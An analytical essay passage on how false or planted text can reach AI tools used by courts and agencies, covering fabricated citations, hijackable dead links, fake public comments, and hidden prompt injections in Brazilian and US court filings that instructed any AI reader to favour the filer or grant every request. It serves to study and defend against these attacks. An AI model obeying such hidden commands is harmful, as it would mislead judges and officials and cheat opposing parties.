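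The largest sum at stake is in a Quebec Superior Court commercial fraud judgment of more than $120 million, which the newspaper La Presse reported on in March 2026. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada cases that do not exist. *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *National*, reports that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. A later *National* article, *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), says only that the decision "appears to contain" fictitious citations. The court of appeal seems not to have ruled as of early December 2026, and it could uphold the result on other grounds even if the citations prove false.

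A clearer example is a private arbitration award made in Quebec in August 2025. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the award cited five sources that did not exist: three court cases, an academic article and an earlier award. It also cited a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point it was cited for. The losing side argued that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to AI, and the Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. The ruling, which the lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) quotes, refers to an earlier judge's warning that fake cases could lead courts to apply law that does not exist.

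In September 2026 Quebec's courts issued joint guidelines for judges. In announcing them, the chief judges ruled out leaving any part of judging to generative AI (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026). CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that judges may not use generative AI as a source of legal authority, but may use it to find information within sources they specify if they verify the result. This exception covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over a chosen set of documents. If one of those documents is poisoned, checking an answer against the same set would not reveal the problem.

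Judges usually first see fake authorities in the parties' filings. Vernier (2026) reports in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* that 284 Canadian judgments had noted misuse of AI by November 2026, 37 of them in Quebec. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia told *National* that he now asks for the full decisions, because most fakes are only a name and a citation. This helps, but the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* produced text for their invented cases when the court demanded it, so the judge also has to get a copy from a source other than the party citing the case.

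Readers need a subscription to check whether many cited US cases exist. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that without Westlaw or Lexis, a reader may be unable to tell whether an unpublished opinion (one the court issued but left out of the printed reports) exists. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free service CanLII covers most court opinions.

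### Would a deliberate fake get as far?

No one appears to have documented a deliberate poisoning of Westlaw, Lexis or another major legal database. The known false citations seem to come from careless use of AI. But a successful attack might go undetected, and people do forge court documents for other purposes. Castel's opinion cites the case of a lawyer who circulated a forged order from a federal magistrate judge, which led his opponent to withdraw an application to an appeals court. Another man received 15 months in prison for using counterfeit orders with forged judges' signatures.

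The Varghese episode shows that false text inside a genuine court document can reach both databases, even when the document identifies it as false. But it doesn't show that an outsider can put text there at will, because Castel chose to attach the fake case, and another judge might have described it in a sentence instead.

The episode is also poor evidence of how quickly the publishers would remove a deliberate fake. This fake was the most publicised in American law, its prose was nonsense, and a librarian was refreshing both databases on the night it arrived. A competent forgery on an obscure point of planning law would have none of these disadvantages. For the same reason, the lack of later citations is little evidence of whether lawyers would cite a fake they had not heard of.

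In the wind turbine case, a developer could cite an invented tribunal ruling that interprets the limit as 50 decibels. If the other side is a resident with no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database, the ruling may go unchecked. If the tribunal then repeats that interpretation in its own decision, the database will contain a real decision that misstates the law. Later lawyers, or an AI assistant, can cite that decision without mentioning the invented one, so checking that the links work will not reveal the error.

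Automatic citation checkers are better at catching nonexistent cases than misrepresentations of real ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had models look for them (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of citations that led to a different case from the one named. It caught 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real case, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

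These checks compare a brief with the sources the checker can access. A brief that accurately describes the tribunal's decision would pass, because the decision does contain the false statement. To find the error, the checker would have to trace the authorities the decision cites back to the regulation.

This attack is still much harder than posting a Reddit comment. The attacker needs a live case, an opponent who doesn't check and a judge who repeats the false point. He also has to put a name on the filing, and courts now routinely fine lawyers for fake citations. Slightly misstating a real case would be safer for him than inventing one, because a misstatement is harder to detect and easier to pass off as a mistake. Filings can also carry other hazards, such as hidden instructions to a model.

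### Dead links in judgments

Judgments also cite web pages, which can change after the court has read them. *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (2013), by Raizel Liebler and June Liebert, found that 29% of the web links in US Supreme Court opinions from 1996 to 2010 no longer worked. *Perma* (2014), by Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig, found that about half of the links in the Court's opinions no longer led to the cited material. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted pages that still load but have different content.

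An attacker can exploit a dead link if its domain name has expired, because anyone can then register it. This has happened at least once, as a joke. Justice Samuel Alito cited a website in a 2011 opinion on violent video games, and after the domain expired, someone bought it and posted a message about how quickly web links disappear.

A malicious buyer could put false evidence at the web address that the Supreme Court cited. A legal database that stores only the judgment would be safe, because the judgment's words would not change. But a research agent that follows the link would find the buyer's text and might trust it because the Court had cited that address. Old links from legal sites could also help the page rank in searches.

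The link-rot figures greatly overstate how many cited addresses an outsider could buy. Many dead links point to pages that a government or university has moved within a site it still owns, and those addresses can't be bought. Nobody seems to have counted how many cited addresses are for sale. The simple remedy is to save a copy of each cited page before it disappears. The Supreme Court keeps copies of web pages cited in its opinions since 2005, and Perma.cc, a service that grew out of Zittrain and Lessig's work, lets courts and authors save a page when they cite it.

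### Archives that accept uploads

Free archives of court documents make the law easier to check, but some accept documents from users. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, gets many of its opinions directly from courts. It also holds a large collection of filings that users supply through RECAP, a browser extension. When someone buys a document from PACER, the federal courts' paid records system, the extension uploads a copy to the archive.

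A user could in principle alter a court filing before uploading it to a free archive, although no such attack appears to be on record. A reader who doubts a file can buy the original from PACER for a few dollars at most, but an AI tool that reads the free copy normally won't. An agency that loads such an archive into its own document store could reduce the risk by taking opinions only from the court's feed and marking user-supplied filings as unverified.

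Westlaw also accepts decisions from lawyers, so free and commercial sources differ less than they appear to. New York's rule of taking the text only from the court protects better against false decisions than a database's reputation does.

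## Hidden instructions and mass submissions in court filings and public comments

Rules about who may supply a judgment don't cover the documents that the parties file and the judge reads before writing it. Reddit moderators can delete a comment, Google can demote a page and Westlaw can decline to include a decision, but a court can't reject a brief for trying to influence the judge, because that is the purpose of a brief.

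As in court, an adversary has a legal right to add text to the record when a US agency proposes a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires the agency to let interested people comment on the proposal, and courts expect it to answer the significant points they raise.

This right removes most of the work that an attacker on the web has to do. A planted web page must outrank other pages to reach the model, but a law clerk who asks an AI tool to summarise a brief has already chosen it. The filer therefore meets the retrieval condition by filing, and only has to meet the generation condition.

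Litigants must sign their filings and face an opponent and possible fines, while people who comment on a federal rule can often stay anonymous, and usually no opponent reads their comments line by line.

### The page and the text layer

A PDF exported from a word processor contains characters and instructions for where to draw them and in what size and colour. A human reader sees the drawn page, but most AI tools extract the characters and ignore how they look, according to Sagin in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for lawyers from the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso. White letters on a white background therefore reach the model as ordinary text, as do letters too small to read or placed just outside the visible page.

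Scanned documents have a similar gap. The page is a photograph, and character-recognition software adds a layer of searchable text behind it. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Judge Schlegel explains that a person looks at the picture while the computer reads the text. The two don't have to match, so the page could show a noise limit of 40 decibels while the text layer contains 50. Lawyers already know this gap from failed redactions, in which a black bar covers a name on the page but leaves it in the text.

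Anyone can check for hidden text by copying a whole page into a plain text editor. Sagin adds that Brazil's National Justice Council, which oversees the country's courts, held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023, so any audit would easily find hidden commands. This may be too optimistic, because converting a file to plain text removes the colour and size that show a sentence was hidden. An auditor would therefore need to know what to search for or go back to the original file.

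Hidden text is a greater risk with a language model than with a search engine because the model may follow it as an instruction. The model receives the filing and the clerk's request in one block of text and sometimes fails to distinguish them. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's technical note to the courts, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), warns that a planted instruction could make a tool leave out an argument, favour one side or give a case a higher priority, and that the resulting summary may still look impartial.

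Nearly all the court cases of 2026 combined hidden text with instructions, which made them easier to recognise as fraud, but either can be used without the other.

### Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction in a worker's claim for overtime, severance and hazard pay. The instruction, in white text on a white background, was for any AI system to answer the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, regardless of any other commands.

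Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were targeting. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* describes the command as an attempt to manipulate the court's own review system. An article in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), the proceedings of a Brazilian law conference, cites the judgment page by page and reports that the judge thought the text was aimed at any AI the opposing party might use and, in theory, at the court's as well. The defendant's lawyer was probably the main target, because the command's wording also fits the defence: only a defendant answers a claim or challenges the claimant's documents. The employer never filed a defence, so the command could not have weakened one.

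Accounts of the discovery differ too. The CONPEDI article says the court found the text when it ran the claim through Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps labour courts review documents and draft decisions. The regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul built Galileu, and labour courts across Brazil now use it. Zeller cites a report by the news outlet G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, says only that Galileu "reportedly" identified the text, while Sagin says the court noticed anomalies in the document. Most likely, Galileu flagged the passage and the judge then changed the font colour to read it. A very similar case occurred in Bahia two months later.

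The fine was about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), or 10% of the value of the claim, which is half the legal maximum. The judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not any system followed the hidden instructions in it. The lack of actual harm affected only the size of the fine.

The more disputed part of the ruling concerns who may punish a lawyer. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure normally leaves that to the bar association, to stop judges from retaliating against lawyers who oppose them forcefully. The judge reasoned that this rule protects lawyers' work in defending clients, which does not include sabotaging the court's systems. Other Brazilian scholars object that a judge could escape the rule by declaring any misconduct to be outside a lawyer's work. The CONPEDI article accepts the ruling on these facts but argues for a specific law. That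 seems the better long-term answer, because the court that imposes the fine may also be the target of the attack.

### Bahia

The lawyer in the Bahia case filed his appeal, dated 6 May, for a motorcycle delivery worker before the Parauapebas ruling came out. The last page contained an instruction in white text, just below the lawyer's name, for the reader's AI system to grant everything the appeal requested.

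The decision by Bahia's regional labour court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, gives the clearest account of how a court caught hidden instructions. While the judge's staff were preparing a draft, Galileu, a tool built by a team at the court, warned of "anomalous imperative behaviour" and highlighted the last two words of the hidden sentence. The staff pasted the appeal into Microsoft Word and found the rest. The court's technology department and the Galileu team then confirmed the finding.

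The judges reasoned that the lawyer had broken his duty of good faith because neither the court nor the opposing party could see the command. They fined him 10% of the value of the claim plus R$30,000, and referred him to the bar association, the federal police and federal prosecutors. Léa Nunes, who wrote the decision, wanted to fine the worker too, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had played no part in the hidden command.

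The court ignored the hidden command and decided the appeal on the evidence, awarding the worker overtime pay that the lower court had refused him. His lawyer had cheated in a case that he could have won, at least in part, honestly. A successful injection would have been hard to detect from the outcome alone, because the court had legitimate reasons to grant some of what the hidden text demanded. Only the written reasons, which compare the witnesses' accounts, make clear that the judges weighed the evidence themselves.

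### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Connecticut case in which Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a weight-loss surgery company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. Throughout a filing in late July, he hid instructions in white 3-point type, about a quarter of normal size. They told any AI model that read the document to agree with it, so that he would get the remedy he wanted. The court used no AI to process filings, but someone there noticed that two of his filings had more white space than the others and found the hidden text.

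Judge Walter Spader Jr. welcomed the use of AI by people who can't afford a lawyer and objected only to concealing instructions in a filing. He reasoned that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, who must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a law firm's note on the ruling, highlights his comparison with an ex parte communication, in which one side speaks to the judge without the other knowing. The comparison places hidden instructions under a long-standing rule and explains why the conduct was wrong even though no AI was reading the filing.

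After an explicit warning, the judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically but still let him file on paper. The penalty suits the offence because white text disappears when someone prints the page, and if the court scans the paper, the new text layer will contain only the text visible on it.

Elliott told Koebler that he had been auditing the court. He said that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the hidden text, and if it did use AI, the text would reveal that. He left out the possibility that an AI tool would follow the instruction and help him without anyone noticing. A harmless marker phrase would have tested the court just as well without asking the tool to take his side. His later filings contained hidden jokes, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip, so he may not have taken the audit very seriously.

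### The cases nobody caught

Most of the other known cases are Brazilian. PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports fines totalling R$32,800 in the state of Paraíba in June. That month, the bar association in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

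Hidden instructions had appeared in filings to Brazil's Supreme Court by September. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer in the court's first such case admitted the tactic and said "anguish" had driven him to it. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that on 1 October Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands aimed at the court's AI systems. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when rioters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

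Brazil probably has so many cases because its courts use AI widely and openly, so lawyers have a reason to hide instructions in filings and the courts have software that can detect them. Judges elsewhere may be receiving such filings without knowing it. Holland & Hart note that US courts differ in their approaches to AI-assisted review and don't always disclose them, so a litigant often can't tell whether software will read a filing.

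None of these cases shows that hidden text changed a decision. They also can't show how often hidden text fails, because all of them were detected. Most of the people caught had written blunt commands in white letters, which a tool that looks for commands can recognise. In Bahia, Galileu's alert responded to the imperative wording. The Bahia decision gives no reason to think that Galileu would have flagged a hidden sentence that stated a false date of dismissal, without any command.

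A 2025 resolution of the National Justice Council requires judges to review AI output critically. The CONPEDI article argues that a successful undetected injection therefore proves the court failed to do so. This goes too far, because a judge can read a summary carefully and still not notice an argument that the tool left out. The Council's own note more realistically warns that human review becomes a formality in a busy court unless the tool shows which page each statement came from and marks suspicious passages.

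Some advice to judges could lead them to penalise innocent parties. On 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas ruling, CIJMG, an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts, circulated *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It tells judges never to let AI decide the merits of a case, but it also offers a standard instruction under which the tool, on finding a hidden command, would draft a section condemning the party responsible and imposing the maximum fine. A false alarm would then reach the judge as a drafted condemnation. Even if the command is real, the party might be innocent, because a lawyer who attaches an outside expert's report may not know what is in its text layer. The centre also suggests asking the party about the text before imposing a penalty, which is much safer.

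### How agencies read mass comments

At least one person normally reads a brief, but it's possible that nobody reads a given public comment, because a controversial US rule can attract hundreds of thousands of them. Agencies have long used software to group identical and nearly identical comments, so that staff can read one copy of a form letter and record how many people sent it. Staff or software then sort the rest by subject, such as cost, health or legal authority, and summarise each group so that the agency can respond.

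Generative AI can take over more of this work than older software, which counts and sorts text, because it can also summarise it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has a generative tool for grouping and summarising comments. Such tools save far more time, but officials may then see only the model's account of what the public wrote.

Grouping by wording is the step that machine-written comments defeat most easily. A common method cuts each comment into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and measures how many sequences two comments share:

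J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of sequences in the two comments. The top of the fraction is the number of sequences found in both, and the bottom is the number found in either. The score ranges from 0, when the comments share no sequences, to 1, when the sets are identical.

Suppose the environmental agency asks the public whether to change its 40-decibel limit for wind turbines. One comment reads "The noise limit should be raised to fifty decibels", which contains seven three-word sequences. A second adds "now" at the end. It has eight sequences and shares seven with the first, so the score is 7/8, or 0.88, and the software groups the two together. A third reads "Homes near turbines can cope with fifty decibels of sound". It supports the same change but shares no sequence with the first, so it scores 0 and counts as a separate view. A language model can write thousands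 of comments like the third in an afternoon.

An agency could instead group comments by embedding, which would put all three together because they have similar meanings. But the group would also include comments from people who sincerely want a higher limit. Grouping can show that 10,000 comments make the same point, but not whether they came from 10,000 residents or one developer.

### Eighteen million fake comments

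The largest known case of fake comments predates the current models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. It received more than 22 million comments. In a 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake.

| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names |
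|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by broadband companies | 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people, without their consent |
| One 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented |

The broadband campaign spent $4.2 million on its comments, or about 50 cents each. It hired marketing firms that were supposed to recruit supporters by offering them gift cards and prize draws. Most of the firms made up people's consent, in some cases by reusing names and addresses they already held. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three of the marketing firms paid a total of more than $4 million in penalties.

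The student had no such budget. He used software that filled in false names and addresses and submitted the comments automatically, so he probably spent little money on his 7.7 million comments. Even in 2017, then, a person could submit comments in bulk without much money, but making them varied was harder. In a separate analysis that year, the data scientist Jeff Kao grouped the comments by meaning and found 1.3 million that favoured repeal and looked different individually but followed a single template, with interchangeable phrases slotted into the same sentence structure.

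Language models removed that obstacle too. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. The federal comment website accepted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments. When Weiss asked people to tell his comments from genuine ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the agency and withdrew the comments. A 2026 model could also give each commenter a plausible job, a street and a reason to complain.

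### CiviClick and the California air rules

A dispute that became public in 2026 shows how hard it is to find out afterwards who really wrote such comments. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

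The Los Angeles Times reported that the district's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and that at least three said they had not written the comments. Environmental groups called for an investigation. CiviClick denies submitting comments without people's consent.

Three denials are a reason to investigate, but the staff checked too few people to establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Some people also forget that they once clicked a button on an advocacy page, while others whose names a campaign has misused may never answer an agency's email. The use of AI doesn't prove that a comment is false either. If a resident reads a machine-written letter, agrees with it and chooses to send it, the letter expresses a real opinion, much as a printed form letter does. The agency needs to know whether the resident agreed, but the text of the comment contains no evidence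 of that.

The comments may not have decided the vote either. Furnace makers, gas companies and property owners had argued against the rules in their own names, and board members had their own views on the cost. But the vote was 7 to 5, so it would have been a tie if one member of the majority had voted the other way.

### False opinion and false facts

Fake comments of this kind misrepresent how many people hold a view. That matters most when decision-makers care about those numbers, as elected officials on a regional board may. It matters less, at least formally, in federal rulemaking, which is not a vote. An agency has to respond to significant arguments, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. The FCC, which repealed its rules in December 2017, maintained that the number of comments had not driven the decision.

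A false factual claim doesn't require mass submissions, because one comment can be enough. Such a comment is poisoning in the same sense as a planted web page. Suppose a commenter cites a nonexistent study to the environmental agency, saying that it surveyed 3,000 households and found no more annoyance at 50 decibels than at 40. A tool that summarises the comments accurately will report that a commenter cited such a study. Unless an official looks for the original, the claim may enter the agency's analysis as submitted evidence.

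The two methods are most dangerous together. If 200 comments under different names and in different words mention the invented study, the tool may describe it as widely cited. *One Shot Dominance* found that models favour claims that several documents repeat, and here the repetitions would look independent. Software that removes duplicates would reduce 200 form letters to one, but it would keep all 200 of these comments. An attacker needs far fewer comments to make a claim look like settled fact than to fake a show of public opinion.

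The claim can also outlast the consultation if the agency later loads the docket (the public file on a proposed rule) into its document store. By then the comment will have an official web address, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

No one appears to have documented a prompt injection in a rulemaking docket. But Regulations.gov, the main federal site for comments, accepts PDF attachments, which could carry white text like that in the Brazilian filings. If a tool summarises comments in batches of a hundred, a command in one comment could, unlike a false fact, change how the model describes the other ninety-nine.

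The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The court cases became public because judges write decisions when they punish someone. An agency that found a hidden command in a comment would have no opponent to notify and usually no power to fine the sender, and might just set the comment aside. Most comments and their attachments are public, so outsiders could check by extracting the text of each attachment and comparing it with what the page shows.

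## What an attack costs and whether it would change a decision

A lawyer who hides an instruction in a brief has to sign the brief and risks a fine, while someone who posts a false noise limit on Reddit risks little more than losing an account. The table compares six ways to get text to a model that officials use. M marks an entry measured in an experiment, R one from a real case or a published rule, and I an inference.

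| Route | Access needed | Likely cost | How long the text lasts | Can anyone trace the author? | Penalty if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web page | A website (R) | 20 minutes' work for the hot dog article (R) | As long as the owner keeps the site running (I) | Often not, if the owner used a false name (I) | Usually just a lower search ranking (R) |
| Editable page | A free account, or none (R) | A few minutes' work (I) | Minutes to about ten years (R) | Seldom beyond a username (I) | Deletion and a ban (R) |
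| Public comment | An online form, which accepted 1,001 machine-written comments in 2019 (M) | About 50 cents each in 2017 (R) | Years, in the public docket (I) | Often not (R) | Usually none, though three marketing firms paid over $4 million (R) |
| Court filing | A live case (R) | Court fees and perhaps a lawyer (I) | As long as the court keeps the file (I) | Yes, through the signature (R) | A fine, about $16,000 in one Brazilian case, or suspension (R) |
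| Legal database | A judge who repeats the text in a decision (R) | A lawsuit (I) | A few days for the Varghese fake, which was famous (R) | Yes, through the filing (I) | A fine for the filing, $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* (R) |
| Agency store | A letter, if staff index letters; otherwise an insider (I) | Almost nothing for a letter (I) | Until staff remove it (I) | An insider usually, a letter-writer seldom (I) | Dismissal for an insider, probably nothing for a letter-writer (I) |

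Only one of the 30 entries comes from an experiment. All five entries for the agency store are inferences, because no agency seems to have publicly described such an attack.

Routes that take little time or money usually give the attacker less certainty. A web page takes 20 minutes to write but may never reach the model, whereas a brief is sure to reach it if a clerk uses the model to summarise the brief. The agency store may be an exception, because a letter costs almost nothing and, if staff index it, competes with only a few other passages on turbine noise.

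Text on editable pages varies most in how long it lasts. Moderators often remove false posts quickly, but some last for years. In their study of research agents, Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", which came to light in 2022. One user had spent about a decade writing more than 200 articles for the Chinese-language Wikipedia about largely invented episodes in medieval Russian history. The articles lasted partly because few readers knew enough about the subject to object.

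### From planted text to a changed decision

Four things have to happen before a planted falsehood can affect a decision. The text must reach the model (R), the model must repeat it (A), the official must rely on the answer (O), and every later check must miss the error (U). The chance of all four is

Pr[all four] = Pr[R] × Pr[A|R] × Pr[O|R, A] × Pr[U|R, A, O]

where each factor is the chance of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Attack experiments measure the chances of retrieval and adoption but almost never the two human steps.

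The next table applies the formula to the false 50-decibel limit for wind turbines. One column covers a permit decision that residents oppose, and the other covers a private note an aide writes early in a legislator's work on the subject. All the numbers are illustrative. The retrieval and adoption numbers are close to what the Cornell Tech researchers found for research agents, and the numbers for the human steps are guesses.

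| Step | Contested permit decision | Early briefing note |
|---|---|---|
| The false limit reaches the model | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The model answers "50 decibels" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The official relies on the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No later check catches the error | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.012 (1.2%) | 0.096 (9.6%) |

The model gives the false limit 24% of the time in both cases, but the error is eight times as likely to survive in the briefing note. The 24% figure is probably too high for this question, because the Cornell Tech tests included no regulation that contradicted the planted text.

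An uncorrected error doesn't always change the outcome. The false noise limit affects the decision only if the wind farm would produce between 40 and 50 decibels at the nearest home, because a quieter farm would meet both the true and false limits and a louder one would exceed both. If half of all projects fall in that range, the chance that the error changes a permit decision drops from 1.2% to 0.6%.

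Halving any one of the four factors halves the total, but they differ in how much they could raise it. In the permit case, the total would rise from 1.2% to 2% if the planted text always reached the model, to 2.4% if the official always relied on the answer, to 3% if the model always repeated the text, and to 12% if the later checks were removed. This makes the later checks the most important safeguard in this example.

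A later check helps only if it doesn't repeat the original mistake. A supervisor who asks the same assistant the same question will probably get the same wrong limit, and one who clicks the citation will find a page that gives that limit, 50 decibels.

### Repeated use

Small chances add up when many officials ask similar questions. If each use has a chance p of producing an error that survives, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one such error in n uses is

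1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1.2%, a hundred permit decisions have a 70% chance of including at least one surviving error. With p at 9.6%, ten briefing notes have a 64% chance.

Real uses are not independent, because they may all depend on the same planted page. Suppose the page has the same 0.6 chance as before of reaching the model, but reaches it either in all hundred permit cases or in none. The chance of at least one surviving error then falls from 70% to 52%. Errors still average 1.2 per hundred decisions, but they are more likely to come in clusters.

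Repetition therefore helps some attackers much more than others. A developer who wants one particular permit gets one attempt, with a 1.2% chance of success, while a trade group that would benefit from looser treatment of any wind farm gets a hundred attempts. People can also repeat an error without asking the model again, for example if the analyst saves the wrong limit in a template that colleagues use for the next twenty permits.

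### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

The best evidence on the human steps comes from an experiment that involved neither AI nor false information. In *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) tested whether Wikipedia affects how judges use precedent. They chose Ireland because its courts work much like those of Britain and the United States, and because only nine of its Supreme Court's decisions had Wikipedia articles in early 2019.

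Law teachers and students at Maynooth University wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 more decisions. The researchers had matched the decisions in pairs by area of law, age and how often judges had cited them. They published one article from each pair, chosen at random, and kept the other offline. The 77 decisions whose articles stayed offline served as the control group.

When a case had a published article, searching for the case's name on Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo almost always returned that article first. The articles were not widely read, though, with a total of 56,733 views by January 2022, or roughly one a day each.

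*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed account, tracked citations until the end of 2020. Having a Wikipedia article raised citations of a decision by 23%, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the articles had no effect. The 2022 draft put the increase at 39%, but a revised version, *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning*, lowered it to 21.8%.

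The whole increase came from the High Court, where major cases begin. Citations there rose by 66%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each decision gained one extra citation about every eight months, or ten a month across all 77 decisions. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no effect. Workload is a likely reason, because the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the appeal courts had one for every 26.

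In most of the extra citations, the judge mentioned the decision as background. Citations supporting the judge's conclusion rose less, and negative citations, where the judge declined to follow the decision, hardly rose. The researchers infer from this imbalance that judges or their staff were using Wikipedia themselves, since lawyers on both sides would have brought in both supporting and negative citations. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because only about 2% of all citations were negative and an increase in them would have been hard to detect.

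The judgments' wording also moved slightly towards that of the published articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose by 0.009 to 0.015, and it rose by about as much when the researchers excluded passages that the articles had quoted from the decisions. This suggests that some judgments include explanations borrowed from the students, but the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the test.

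The experiment did not test whether any case was decided differently. The researchers could not get the lawyers' filings, so they could not rule out that lawyers had read Wikipedia and passed its content on to the judges. Flanagan also told the Irish solicitors' magazine Law Society Gazette (*User-generated content affects judicial decisions*) that the study could not distinguish between judges and their assistants.

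The articles were also accurate, with law teachers supervising the students. Wikipedia's editors might have removed a false article, or a judge who knew the precedent might have spotted the error. But an attacker would not need to write anything obviously false. Thompson and colleagues point out that a litigant could anonymously edit the article on a precedent to make it look more helpful to his case, or less relevant. The judge might then treat the litigant's own argument as a neutral summary. An AI assistant that searches the web could repeat that summary to judges who never open Wikipedia.

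### The glyphosate review

A dispute over a weedkiller shows how long a misleading source can last in official documents, even without AI. In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. Its three named authors, all scientists from outside Monsanto, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans.

According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), company emails released in a 2017 lawsuit showed that Monsanto employees had written a review of glyphosate's safety. In one email, an employee suggested "keeping the cost down" on another paper the same way, by having Monsanto write it and outside scientists edit and sign it. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review's acknowledgements properly credited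 Monsanto's scientists.

Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes traced the review's influence and describe the results in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was among the 0.1% most cited works on glyphosate, and the vast majority of papers that cited it did not mention its origins. A 2011 Canadian Forest Service publication used it to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited it without a warning even after the emails came out.

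New Zealand's health service did the same in its 2024 guidelines for officers who investigate drifting farm chemicals, as Kaurov notes in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add notes about the ghost-writing, but more senior editors removed the notes. Those who defended citing the review argued that it had passed peer review and that nobody had retracted it.

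The journal retracted the paper quickly once someone asked. Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal in July 2025, its editors investigated within a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled it, told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint to reach him directly. The evidence had been public for eight years, and the paper had carried no warning during that time. A retrieval system that checked only for retractions would have accepted the paper throughout those years.

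It is much less clear whether the review changed any regulatory decision. The retraction notice, which Nestle quotes, refers to a "significant impact on regulatory decision-making". The European Union's food safety agency (EFSA) disagrees about its own work. Its *Statement regarding the EU assessment of glyphosate and the so-called “Monsanto papers”* (2017) explains that EFSA's experts relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data. The review was one of two papers under suspicion among about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. The EU's chemicals agency (ECHA) also reported no effect on its assessment, in its *Response to your request for a statement regarding the EU assessment* (2017).

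Both agencies were defending their own work, but EFSA's explanation is plausible. A review adds little for experts who already have the studies it summarises. The assessment still depends on industry, because companies also sponsor many of the original studies, though certified laboratories carry them out.

New Zealand scientists disagree about the review's effect there. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist, argues that it influenced a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's environmental regulator because the assessment cited it, but a citation alone doesn't show influence. Melanie Kah, also quoted by Science Media Centre, thinks the effect on current decisions is probably minimal because regulators examine hundreds of experimental studies.

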